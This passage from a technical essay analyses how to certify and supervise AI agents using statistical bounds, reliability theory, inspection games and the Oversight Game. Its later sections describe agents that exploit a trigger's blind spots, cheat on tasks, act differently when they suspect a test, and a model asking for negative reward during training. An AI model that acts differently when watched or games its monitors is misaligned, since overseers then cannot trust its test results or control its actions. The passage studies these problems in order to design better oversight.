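
*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of promise to other measures of error. For each candidate threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit, and keeps the threshold if that hypothesis is rejected. The paper also describes a less conservative correction, fixed-sequence testing. The company would start with the strictest threshold, loosen it one step at a time and stop at the first threshold that fails the test. Each test can then use the full δ. In the example,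 the company could have certified a limit of about 1 in 31,000 while still flagging 1% of actions, if it had chosen that limit in advance.

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss on the next case. For an agent, the loss could be 1 if an action is both dangerous and unflagged, and 0 otherwise. If k of n calibration actions have a loss of 1, the method picks the loosest threshold for which

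(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 10,000 calibration actions and a limit of 1 in 1,000, conformal risk control tolerates nine missed dangers in the calibration set. A 95% guarantee for a single threshold would tolerate only four. Conformal risk control allows more because it limits the expected miss rate, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains is an average over possible calibration samples as well as future cases. An unlucky sample can therefore produce a threshold that exceeds the limit for as long as it is in use. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp tissue missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, which means that many individual splits exceeded the limit.

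Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The dangerous share of unreviewed actions can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove mostly harmless actions from the unreviewed group. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a looser guarantee for this case. The limit on the error rate becomes

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1)

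Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases when one case is removed (not the number of candidates), and E[K] is its average. With 10,000 calibration actions and an α of 1 in 1,000, an average movement of five places would double the limit.

### The price of a loose bound

The choice of bound can matter more than the choice of method. Hoeffding's inequality is a popular bound that works for any loss between 0 and 1. For a single threshold, it adds the following allowance to the measured risk:

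√[ln(1/δ)/(2n)]

With 10,000 unreviewed calibration actions and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance for sampling error of about 0.012. The exact binomial bound for a sample with no losses is about 0.0003, which is 41 times smaller. Hoeffding's bound is larger because it has to cover losses that vary as much as a coin toss, and losses from rare dangers vary far less.

For the example company, 0.012 is too large to be useful. It is more than 100 times the share of all actions that are dangerous, so the company could not certify even the level of safety it would have with no trigger. The next table gives the number of clean labels each bound requires at 95% confidence.

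| Limit on dangerous share | Exact bound, one threshold | Exact bound, best of 20 thresholds | Hoeffding, one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 150 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 15 billion |

Choosing among 20 thresholds only doubles the amount of labelling required, but using Hoeffding's inequality multiplies it by 50 at the loosest limit and by 50,000 at the strictest.

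### The limits CASEL could not certify

Zhang and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to certify CASEL, their simulated rule for allocating safeguards. An action's loss was 0 if it succeeded and otherwise equalled the harm it did, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested 20 thresholds at 90% confidence with 40,000 calibration actions.

The actions that CASEL ran directly had a true average loss of 0.0048. Hoeffding's allowance added about 0.010, so the researchers could certify CASEL without further restriction only for limits of 0.015 or more. To certify a limit of 0.014, they had to cut the share of actions that ran directly from 69.1% to 62.3%. They could not certify a lower limit, even though CASEL would have met a limit of 0.005. With 160,000 calibration actions, they could certify a limit of 0.009, but they could certify 0.008 in only 8 of 20 runs. The true loss never exceeded a certified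 limit.

A better bound would have helped more than the extra data. *Learn then Test* includes one that handles graded losses and is much tighter when those losses are small. If the measured loss had equalled the true loss of 0.0048, this bound would have been about 0.0063 with the original 40,000 actions.

Even the certified limits are loose when converted to money. If a loss of 1 represented the example company's $30 million extreme loss, a limit of 0.014 would allow an average loss of $420,000 per unreviewed action.

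The guarantee also requires calibration actions to be independent, but actions within one task tend to go wrong together. Zhang and colleagues therefore used only one action from each simulated task. The example company's agents complete 10,000 runs a month, so collecting its 200,000 calibration actions, one from each run, would take 20 months.

### Delegating financial questions

The exact bound can also require thousands of labels. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one model answers a question and another scores the answer from 0 to 1 and suggests corrections. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If an answer reaches the minimum score within that many rounds, the system releases it without human review. Otherwise, the question goes to an expert.

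To calibrate the rules, the method randomly assigns each pilot question a candidate minimum score and runs the system until an answer reaches that score or the rounds run out. An expert judges only the answer that passes. An answer that passes in round three provides evidence about every rule that has the same minimum score and allows at least three rounds. The method then applies an exact binomial test to each rule, corrects for the number of tests, and picks the approved rule that releases the most answers. Cho and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate among released answers will be at most α, even if both models perform poorly.

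The method was tested on 8,495 questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5% and 90% confidence. The best rule released only answers that received a perfect score within ten rounds. On new questions, it released 25% of answers, and 1.2% of those were wrong. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the method approved this rule in only 3 of 30 trials and sent every question to an expert in the other 27. With 5,000 evaluations, it chose the rule in 29 of 30 trials.

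The strict rule was hard to approve partly because few answers earned the perfect score it required. The two lower candidate thresholds let through far more answers, so they used up most of the evaluations. At most about 130 of the first 1,000 evaluations concerned the strict rule, which needed at least 88 without a single error to be approved.

Simpler rules that used no expert evaluations did worse. They released an answer after three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95, which automated 77% to 87% of questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of the released answers were wrong.

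On 1,676 harder questions, the perfect-score rule had an error rate of 1.48% in the calibration data. Even so, 800 evaluations were not enough to approve it for a 5% error limit in any of 30 trials. They were enough for a 10% limit in 22 of the trials.

Retries made the scores less reliable on these questions. With a minimum score of 0.90, 13.5% of the answers that passed in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first passed in later rounds. An agent that retries after a block might similarly reach a dangerous action that the trigger allows. A company should therefore calibrate the trigger on the final result of the whole process, including retries.

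The number of evaluations needed grows as the true error rate approaches the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, a system with a 5% error rate needed 600 evaluations to reach its automation target reliably, and one with a 9% error rate needed 16,300. Cho and Sun prove that even a method that chooses adaptively which answers to evaluate cannot avoid this kind of growth.

A 5% limit may be acceptable for wrong answers that someone can correct later. It would be useless for the example company's dangerous actions, because they make up only 0.01% of all actions even before any review.

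### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit applies to the average across all unreviewed actions. Suppose 1 in 10,000 unreviewed actions is dangerous, 1% of unreviewed actions are payments, and all the dangerous ones are payments. Then 1 in 100 unreviewed payments is dangerous, even though the company has met its limit. The company could calibrate a separate threshold for payments, but it would need enough labelled payments to do so.

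For the same reason, the guarantee covers only the exact group of actions the company tested. If the company later exempts some harmless actions from the trigger, the remaining unreviewed actions may be more dangerous on average.

Future actions must also resemble the calibration actions. A new model, a new kind of task or an attacker can break this assumption. Suppose the company has certified a limit of 1 in 100,000 and then gives its agents a new tool. If 1% of unreviewed actions use the tool and 1 in 100 of those is dangerous, the overall rate rises to about 11 times the limit. An attacker can raise the rate further by searching for dangerous actions with low risk scores, which a random sample of past work would not contain.

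The remedy is to recalibrate after each change. Zhang and colleagues mention a system for checking AI answers that worked poorly on new sources of text but recovered with 100 to 200 new labels. At the example company, 100 to 200 labeled actions would include almost no dangerous ones, so the company would have to wait months for a new guarantee.

### Small risks over many actions

The formula for a clean audit, (1 − r)^n, also gives the chance that an agent takes n actions without a dangerous one. If r is 1 in 1,000,000, the agent has only a 37% chance of taking a million actions without a dangerous one. The table extends this to lower rates for an agent that takes a million unreviewed actions a month. The last column uses the rule of three.

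| Chance of danger per action | Chance of a month with none | Chance of a year with none | Clean labels needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 0.0006% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 30% | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 89% | 300 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 99% | 3 billion |

To certify a 99% chance of a month without a dangerous action, the company would need to label 300 million actions, which is 25 years of its agents' work, and find none dangerous.

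### Why testing alone is not enough

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

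Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. An agent in a sandbox can also run faster than in normal use, and in many copies. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

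Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system with a clean record has only an even chance of repeating it, whether the record is measured in hours or actions. After a million clean actions, there is a 50% chance that the next million will be clean. Raising that chance to 99% requires 99 million clean actions.

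Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the program that judges the results is right. Cong and colleagues' automated audit could check 300 million actions for $840,000. But at the 6% false-alarm rate from its test, it would raise 18 million false alarms and still miss some dangerous actions.

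### Prior evidence and formal limits

The main reply to these arguments is that a company has evidence about a system beyond its test results. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in their 1993 paper but show how strong that evidence has to be. An observer who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe it before testing. A developer's record gives limited support. If all n previous products met the requirement, and the observer knows nothing else, the next one has a (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting it, which is 90% after eight successes.

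Ashmore (2014) argues more optimistically, in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits others attributed to them, because what testing can establish depends on the system and the available evidence.

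They now put more weight on the probability that software has no relevant fault at all, which doesn't shrink as the number of actions grows. Suppose the company gives its agents no credentials for the production database and is 99% sure it set the permissions correctly. The chance that an agent ever deletes the database is at most 1%, whether the agents take a million actions or a billion. By contrast, a trigger that lets through one deletion in a million actions will almost certainly let one through eventually.

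*Design for Validation* proposes designing systems from the start so that their reliability doesn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. A company can also combine a simple rule that may be perfect, such as a limit on permissions, with a more complex and certainly imperfect check, such as the trigger. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that a suitable design can reduce the assessment to simple arithmetic. For example, if the trigger misses ten dangerous actions a month, and there is a 1% chance that the permissions fail to stop them, the expected number that get through both is at most 0.1 a month.

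A proof that the permissions work applies only to a formal description of the system. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs, but not the risk that the description differs from the real system. For instance, a proof about database credentials would not cover a password left in a file the agent can read.

Formal limits work best when the danger depends on the type of action. A permission can stop an agent from sending anything to a marketing partner, but it cannot distinguish a harmless loyalty form from one that breaks company policy. If the agent's job is to send such forms, the company still needs a trigger or a reviewer to check the contents of each one.

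## Agents that respond to how they are monitored

The calculations so far treat the miss rate, m, as a fixed property of the trigger. But m also depends on which dangerous actions the agent attempts, and those may depend on how the company monitors it. Training can create this dependence without any deliberate choice, as when the Road Runner agent found a position that the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. Before acting, a more capable agent might also consider its chance of being caught. Economists have long studied people who do this, such as taxpayers and borrowers, and have modelled how much checking it takes to change their behaviour.

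### When inspection deters

Suppose an agent gains g from a violation that nobody sees and loses P if an inspector catches it, both compared with following the rules. If the inspector checks each action with probability v, the agent's expected gain from a violation is

(1 − v)g − vP

This is zero or less when

v ≥ g/(g + P)

If P is nine times g, the agent is indifferent when the inspector checks 10% of actions, so the inspector should check slightly more than that. *Timely inspection and deterrence* states the condition in words: inspections deter a violation when illegal behaviour has a smaller expected gain than legal behaviour.

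If inspectors recognise only a share c of the violations they examine, the required inspection rate rises to g/[c(g + P)]. The table applies this formula to the example company's million actions a month, assuming each inspection takes 30 seconds.

| Penalty, P | Share to inspect if c = 100% | Hours a month | Share to inspect if c = 50% | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 50% | 4,167 | 100% | 8,333 |
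| 9g | 10% | 833 | 20% | 1,667 |
| 99g | 1% | 83 | 2% | 167 |
| 999g | 0.1% | 8 | 0.2% | 17 |

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of violations. At that detection rate, even checking every action deters violations only if P is at least 6.4 times g.

The condition must hold for every kind of action the agent can tell apart. In the earlier weighted audit, the company checked half of the unflagged actions just below the threshold but only about 0.5% of the others. If P is 9g, that audit deters violations in the first group but not in the second.

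### Random checks and commitment

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models of an inspector who has too few resources to check everything and an agent who may want to hide something. In the simplest version, no predictable strategy is stable. If the inspector checks everything, the agent complies, and the inspector could save money by stopping. Once the inspector stops, the agent has a reason to violate, which gives the inspector a reason to start again. Checking every tenth action also fails, because the agent can comply on those actions and violate on the others.

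In the only stable outcome, both sides randomize. The inspector checks with probability g/(g + P), which makes the agent indifferent between violating and complying. If an inspection costs k and catching a violation prevents a loss of L, the agent violates with probability k/L, which makes the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking. k/L is also the threshold in the escalation formula with a perfect reviewer.

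Suppose k is $1, L is $100,000 and P is 9g. The agent then commits one violation per 100,000 actions, or ten a month. The company spends $100,000 inspecting a tenth of the actions, catches one violation on average and loses $900,000 from the other nine. The total is $1 million, the same as inspecting everything, so randomising saves nothing by itself.

The saving comes from the inspector announcing a strategy and being bound by it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If the company commits to inspecting slightly more than 10% of actions, whatever it finds, the agent does best by complying every time, and the monthly cost falls to just over $100,000.

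Such a commitment is hard to keep because the inspections find no violations if they succeed in deterring them. After a year, a manager would see $1.2 million spent with nothing found, and might cut the programme that was preventing the violations. The company should also decide whether to inspect each action independently of the others. With a fixed monthly quota, an agent that knew the quota had run out would face no deterrent until the next month.

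### Checking only some reports

An inspector can save more by using what the other party reports. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies contracts such as one between an investor and a firm, where only the firm knows how much it has earned. The investor can learn the truth only if someone pays for an audit.

Suppose the firm earns either $100 or $20, and owes the investor $30 after a good year but only $10 after a bad one. Under Townsend's basic rule, the investor audits the firm whenever it reports a bad year and never when it reports a good one. Firms that report good years all pay the same amount, so they gain nothing by misstating how good the year was. A firm that falsely reports a bad year is always audited. Ordinary debt works much like this, with a costly examination only when the borrower defaults. So does insurance with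 a deductible, where the insurer examines only the larger losses.

Townsend then showed that random audits can do better than his own fixed rule. He called this a major criticism of the rule, and noted that bank and tax audits already seemed to be partly random. In the example, a firm that lies about a good year gains $20 if no audit follows. If an audit that exposes the lie costs the firm its whole $100, the firm ends up $70 worse off than if it had paid honestly. By the deterrence condition, auditing 20/(20 + 70), or about 22%, of bad-year reports is then enough. A risk-averse firm, which is what Townsend assumed, would need even fewer audits. If penalties could grow without limit, the investor could bring the audit rate as close to zero as it liked, but not to zero.

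The lesson for agents is to check the reports that an agent would gain from falsifying. Just as a firm that wants to pay less has a reason to claim a bad year, an agent that wants to avoid review has a reason to claim that an action is routine, that the user authorised it or that a backup exists. A company that reviews only the actions its agent reports as risky is checking the reports least likely to be lies. It would learn more by randomly checking the claims that let an action skip review.

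Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth and that the firm understands and cares about the penalty. Either assumption may fail for an AI agent.

### What counts as a penalty for an agent

In reinforcement learning, the penalty is a lower reward, so the deterrence condition can apply even to a program that does not reason about inspection. If random checks during training detect violations and the penalties are large enough, violations become less common.

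But a trigger misses some kinds of dangerous action more often than others. Suppose an agent takes 100 dangerous actions a month. The trigger always catches the 90 of one kind and always misses the 10 of another, so m is 10%. If the company penalises every flagged action in training until the first kind disappears, the same 10 dangerous actions still run, but m is now 100%. Flags fall to zero, and if the company keeps using the old miss rate, the formula that estimates misses from the number of flagged dangers also gives zero. The penalties have reduced the total danger, but the company no longer has any sign of what remains. If the missed kind also earns more reward, training will make it more common.

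OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially make models harder to monitor, even at the largest scale then in use. That result concerns how much a monitor can learn about a model in general, so a particular company's trigger could still have a blind spot.

After training, a company can block an action, end a session, withdraw permissions or replace the model. These measures penalize the agent only if they frustrate something it is trying to achieve, and nobody knows how much weight current agents give them. Even a negative reward during training may not deter an agent. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes considered, during training, how its actions might shape later models. In some cases it asked the company to exclude its output from training, or asked for a negative reward, which shows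 that it was not treating that reward as something to avoid.

Much of the penalty that deters people is future loss, such as the years of wages an employee loses if caught stealing. Suppose each future task is worth 1 to an agent and a violation is worth 5. If the agent would lose 45 future tasks when caught, P is 45 and a 10% inspection rate is enough. With five tasks left to lose, the rate has to be 50%. On the last task the agent has no future tasks to lose, so the rate has to be 100% to remove the gain. An agent that starts each job in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones, may always be on its last task. OpenAI's example suggests that some models take an interest in their successors, but a company can't rely on this to favour compliance.

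Deterrence also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, because an agent that wrongly believes it has permission to delete a folder doesn't expect a penalty for doing so.

### Acts that cannot be undone

A later inspection can help only if it comes in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines the *critical time* as the longest an inspector can take to detect a violation and still meet the purpose of the agreement. Suppose the company can restore a database within 24 hours of its deletion, and it checks for deletions once a week at an unpredictable moment. The chance of a check within those 24 hours is about one in seven, which is above the 10% needed for deterrence when P is 9g. But if deterrence failed, about six in seven deletions would still be permanent.

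Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, assume that the inspector's loss rises in proportion to the time between violation and detection. This assumption suits an exposed password that attackers may use at any moment, but not an irreversible act such as publishing customer data, where most of the harm may occur at once, leaving effectively no time for detection to limit it.

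Penalties are also limited, but the gain from a single act may have no limit. If the gain is 99 times the most the company can take away from the agent, the required inspection rate is 99%. If an act would put the agent beyond the company's reach, the company could not penalize it at all. For these actions, the company has to rely on permissions, or on a reviewer who approves or rejects the action before it runs.

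### The Oversight Game

In inspection games, the two sides want different things. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead models an agent and a reviewer who largely share aims but both find oversight costly. At each step, an existing agent proposes an action, and a control layer chooses whether to *play* (act alone) or *ask*. At the same time, the reviewer chooses whether to *trust* or *oversee*. The reviewer can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the control layer asks and the reviewer oversees.

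The reviewer therefore cannot override an agent that chooses to play. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention would be impractical or impossible. The rule makes safety depend entirely on the agent's incentive to ask, but a trigger can stop an action the agent never asked about.

The model builds on the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), in which a robot decides once whether to let a person switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to allow this, because the person's decision is evidence of what they want. Overman and Bayati extend the choice to many steps and replace the uncertainty with learning from experience.

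Their first theorem assumes a *Markov potential game*. In such a game, a shared function Φ tracks both players' incentives: when one player alone changes behaviour, that player's expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ. The reviewer's total can also contain a separate term, U, which depends only on what the agent does. The theorem assumes that U does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, so the reviewer gets no separate benefit from being asked. For such a switch at a single point:

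Change in agent's reward = change in Φ

Change in reviewer's reward = change in Φ + change in U

If the agent gains from the switch, Φ has risen. Since U has not fallen, the reviewer is no worse off.

The guarantee follows almost entirely from its assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same reward, so anything that benefits one also benefits the other. Overman and Bayati also cover players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward departs from a shared one by up to κ per step, the reviewer can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, that is 400κ, so small differences in reward can add up to a large loss.

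In the second theorem, both players share one reward, with a penalty for each unsafe action and a small penalty for each question and each act of oversight. The theorem assumes that the designer can specify which actions are unsafe and that some combination of the players' behaviours avoids them completely. Under these assumptions, the completely safe combination with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the small penalties by changing only its own behaviour without giving up safety.

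This does not guarantee that the players will reach the safe combination. The next table shows the shared reward when the proposed action is unsafe and oversight would correct it. It uses the settings from Overman and Bayati's first experiment, where the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

| | Reviewer trusts | Reviewer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
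| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is by far the best result, but playing and trusting is also stable. If the reviewer always trusts, an agent that starts asking loses 0.1 without changing the outcome. If the agent never asks, a reviewer who starts overseeing also loses 0.1 with no benefit. The first theorem also holds here. When the reviewer trusts everything, an agent that switches from asking to playing leaves both players slightly better off, and the unsafe action runs either way.

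A large enough penalty makes the best overall combination safe if every unsafe combination causes a violation with at least some minimum probability. As in the deterrence condition, the penalty must be very large when violations are rare. With the same costs and γ at 0.99, it must exceed 2,000 if the minimum probability is 1%, and 200,000 if it is 0.01%.

### The gridworld and tool-use experiments

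In both of Overman and Bayati's experiments, the players learned to cooperate. In the first, an agent had learned an efficient route to a goal on a 10-by-12 grid, and the researchers then put lava in three places on that route. The simulated reviewer could recognise danger but didn't know where the goal was, so it corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached the goal. Both players' rates of intervention fell from about 50% to 28.2%, so the agent still asked at more than a quarter of its steps.

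The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email, payment services and smart locks. In one, the user asks the assistant to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to buy or how much. Two language models with about 30 billion parameters played the agent and the reviewer. They were trained on 114 scenarios and tested on the other 30. The figures are averages over ten runs.

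| | Agent asked | Reviewer oversaw |
|---|---|---|
| Risky points | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe points | 3.9% | 2.7% |

At these rates, the example company's agents would fail to ask about fewer than one of their 100 dangerous actions a month. They would also ask about roughly 39,000 harmless ones. Answering those questions would take 325 hours, compared with 84 hours for the flags in the original example.

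The scenarios were also easier than real work. Each had only two or three decision points, acting alone at a risky point usually led to harm, and oversight always led to a safe next step. The "human" reviewer was a language model that learned alongside the agent and received the same reward. Overman and Bayati say tests with real people have yet to be done. A person who habitually approves requests resembles the reviewer who always trusts, and training an agent with such a person could teach it to stop asking.

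### When agents recognise tests

Inspection can deter an agent only if the agent behaves differently when it expects inspection. Such an agent is also harder to test reliably, because if it recognises a test, it may not behave as it would in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models are becoming harder to oversee and can suspect they are being tested.

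A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

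An earlier experiment, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, edited models' written reasoning. Removing the suspicion that they were being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's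 result, since the added line also mentioned what the benchmark measured.

A company therefore can't correct its test results by a standard factor. The true base rate would be nearly five times the rate in tests if its agents behaved like Fable 5.2 in that one environment, but lower than the rate in tests if they behaved like Hsu and Arnesen's models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how recognising a test changes the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for that model, but this figure doesn't show whether the choices became safer, or by how much.

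A trigger's miss rate can change with the agent's mix of dangerous actions, even if the trigger stays the same. Suppose a trigger misses 5% of conspicuous dangerous actions and 50% of subtle ones. If 90% of an agent's dangerous actions in tests are conspicuous, the measured miss rate is 9.5%. If only half are conspicuous in real use, the actual rate is 27.5%. Planted commands that never pass through the agent can test the trigger without this problem, but they can't show what mix of dangerous actions the agent produces in real use.

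Evidence from real use can fill that gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and Hsu and Arnesen's team has begun to track the difference between the two settings. For a company's own agents, the most direct check is a random audit of ordinary work. If the company draws the sample after the actions have run, the agent cannot tell which ones an auditor will examine.

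## Choosing how much to supervise

An audit finds a dangerous action only after the agent has taken it. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much damage builds up before the audit and whether someone can still undo it.

### Reversible harm and the time to detection

Suppose an agent changes a setting, and the company's online shop starts charging the wrong prices. The mistake costs money every hour, but restoring the setting stops the loss. For harm like this,

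Expected monthly loss = λ × τ × h

λ is the number of dangerous actions that run in a month, τ is the average time until someone notices and reverses one, and h is the damage each one does per hour. The table uses assumed values of λ = 8 and h = $500.

| Time to detection | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $667 |
| 2 hours | $8,000 |
| 1 day | $96,000 |
| 1 week | $672,000 |

Halving the time to detection saves as much as halving the number of dangerous actions, so a company can choose between a better trigger and faster detection. A random audit of 1% of actions won't provide fast detection, because it skips 99 of every 100 missed actions. Alarms, automatic tests and customer complaints do more to speed up detection.

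Many actions also do damage that nobody can undo. If F is that part of the damage, then

Expected monthly loss = λ × (F + τh)

A later review can shorten τ but leaves F unchanged. Avoiding F requires stopping the action before it runs. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Ending such an exposure prevents further copying but can't recall copies already made.

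It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) counts an action as irreversible if no remedy exists or the remedy costs too much. It also gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the tools the agent has, so it is known before work begins. But the same tool can do reversible and irreversible things. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes, using rules based partly on what the agent asks the tool to do.

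Their program paused for approval at the harmful action in all 29 recorded runs where they could trace an attack to a particular action. A simpler rule that only separated reading from writing paused there in 18 of them. The program added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Because there were only 29 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. The classes are also uncertain, because an AI-assisted reviewer who rated 148 cases agreed with the researchers' label in only 75.

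A company can make more of its agents' actions reversible. The design in *Parallax* (2026) saves a copy of any file, configuration or database record before an agent overwrites or deletes it. This turns much of F into damage that a later review can limit. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments show that recovery also depends on what has changed since the agent acted. If customers place orders after an agent damages a database, restoring the old copy would delete those orders. Saved copies don't help with emails or payments to outsiders, and *Parallax* recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

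### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period is important. That period has to be much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system, so that they can correct mistakes before the damage becomes serious. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do irreversible harm before anyone responds.

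Christiano states this as a bound. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, and k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Over T decisions, the system should fall short of one that always acts as people want by no more than about

ρ × k × √T

If ρ is $100 and k is 1, the bound on the shortfall is about $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision, ignoring constants. Over 100 million decisions, it falls to 1 cent per decision. If one decision could lose $30 million, the bound for a million decisions is $30 billion, which is too large to be useful. Slow responses also raise the bound. At a million actions a month, a week's delay makes k about 230,000 and raises the bound for a million $100 decisions to $23 billion, far more than the $100 million the agent could lose by getting every decision wrong.

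Theorists have proved bounds of this form for a simple class of learning problems, but Christiano offers only an informal argument for neural networks. He introduced the distinction to isolate the research problem of finding a good training objective, not as a rule for supervising agents. It still explains why later review can be enough in one setting and useless in another.

The main objection is that small decisions can add up. Christiano himself describes a world where safeguards force every large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people can't understand the pieces, the situation could still deteriorate even though no single decision is high-stakes.

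*low vs high stakes alignment* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires 100 preconditions, each harmless by itself. An audit of 1% of actions would have a 63% chance of sampling at least one of them, but an auditor who judged that step alone would pass it. The post suggests either counting the preconditions as harmful or treating the whole sequence as a high-stakes failure, but doesn't choose between the two. In practice, a company would have to judge each action and also track what an agent accumulates, such as credentials, permissions and customer records.

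### A mixed policy

The escalation rule from earlier, q > k/(cL), shows why different actions need different amounts of supervision. Suppose a review costs k = $1 and the reviewer catches c = 70% of dangerous actions. An action that could lose L = $30 million is worth reviewing if its chance q of being dangerous exceeds 1 in 21 million. We cannot show that the actions a trigger leaves unflagged are that safe, so a person should approve every action of this kind, whatever its score. For an edit that would cost $20 to reverse, the threshold is 1 in 14, so almost every such edit should run immediately.

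| Kind of action | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Could do extreme harm and isn't needed for the job | Remove the agent's access | Deleting the production database |
| Irreversible, with a large possible loss | A person approves each one | Sending customer data to a partner |
| Uncertain effects or moderate loss | The trigger decides which to flag | Running an unfamiliar shell command |
| Changes nothing or is easy to reverse | Run, log and audit a sample | Editing a file under version control |

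Access limits come first because they reduce the number of actions that need approval. Monitoring is meant to catch the failures nobody predicted. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that access limits matter, but point out that relying on them alone assumes the designers can predict every failure.

The approval list also has to be short. If the example company's agents take 8,000 irreversible actions a month, approving them all means 400 decisions each working day, or more than three hours of work. Many irreversible actions are trivial, like sending a routine confirmation email, so the company could require approval only for those that could cause a large loss.

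Even logging takes resources, and recording every model call and reasoning step can be impractical, as in Srikumar and Nguyen's example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They recommend logging in less detail and monitoring high-stakes uses more heavily. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the light check flagged.

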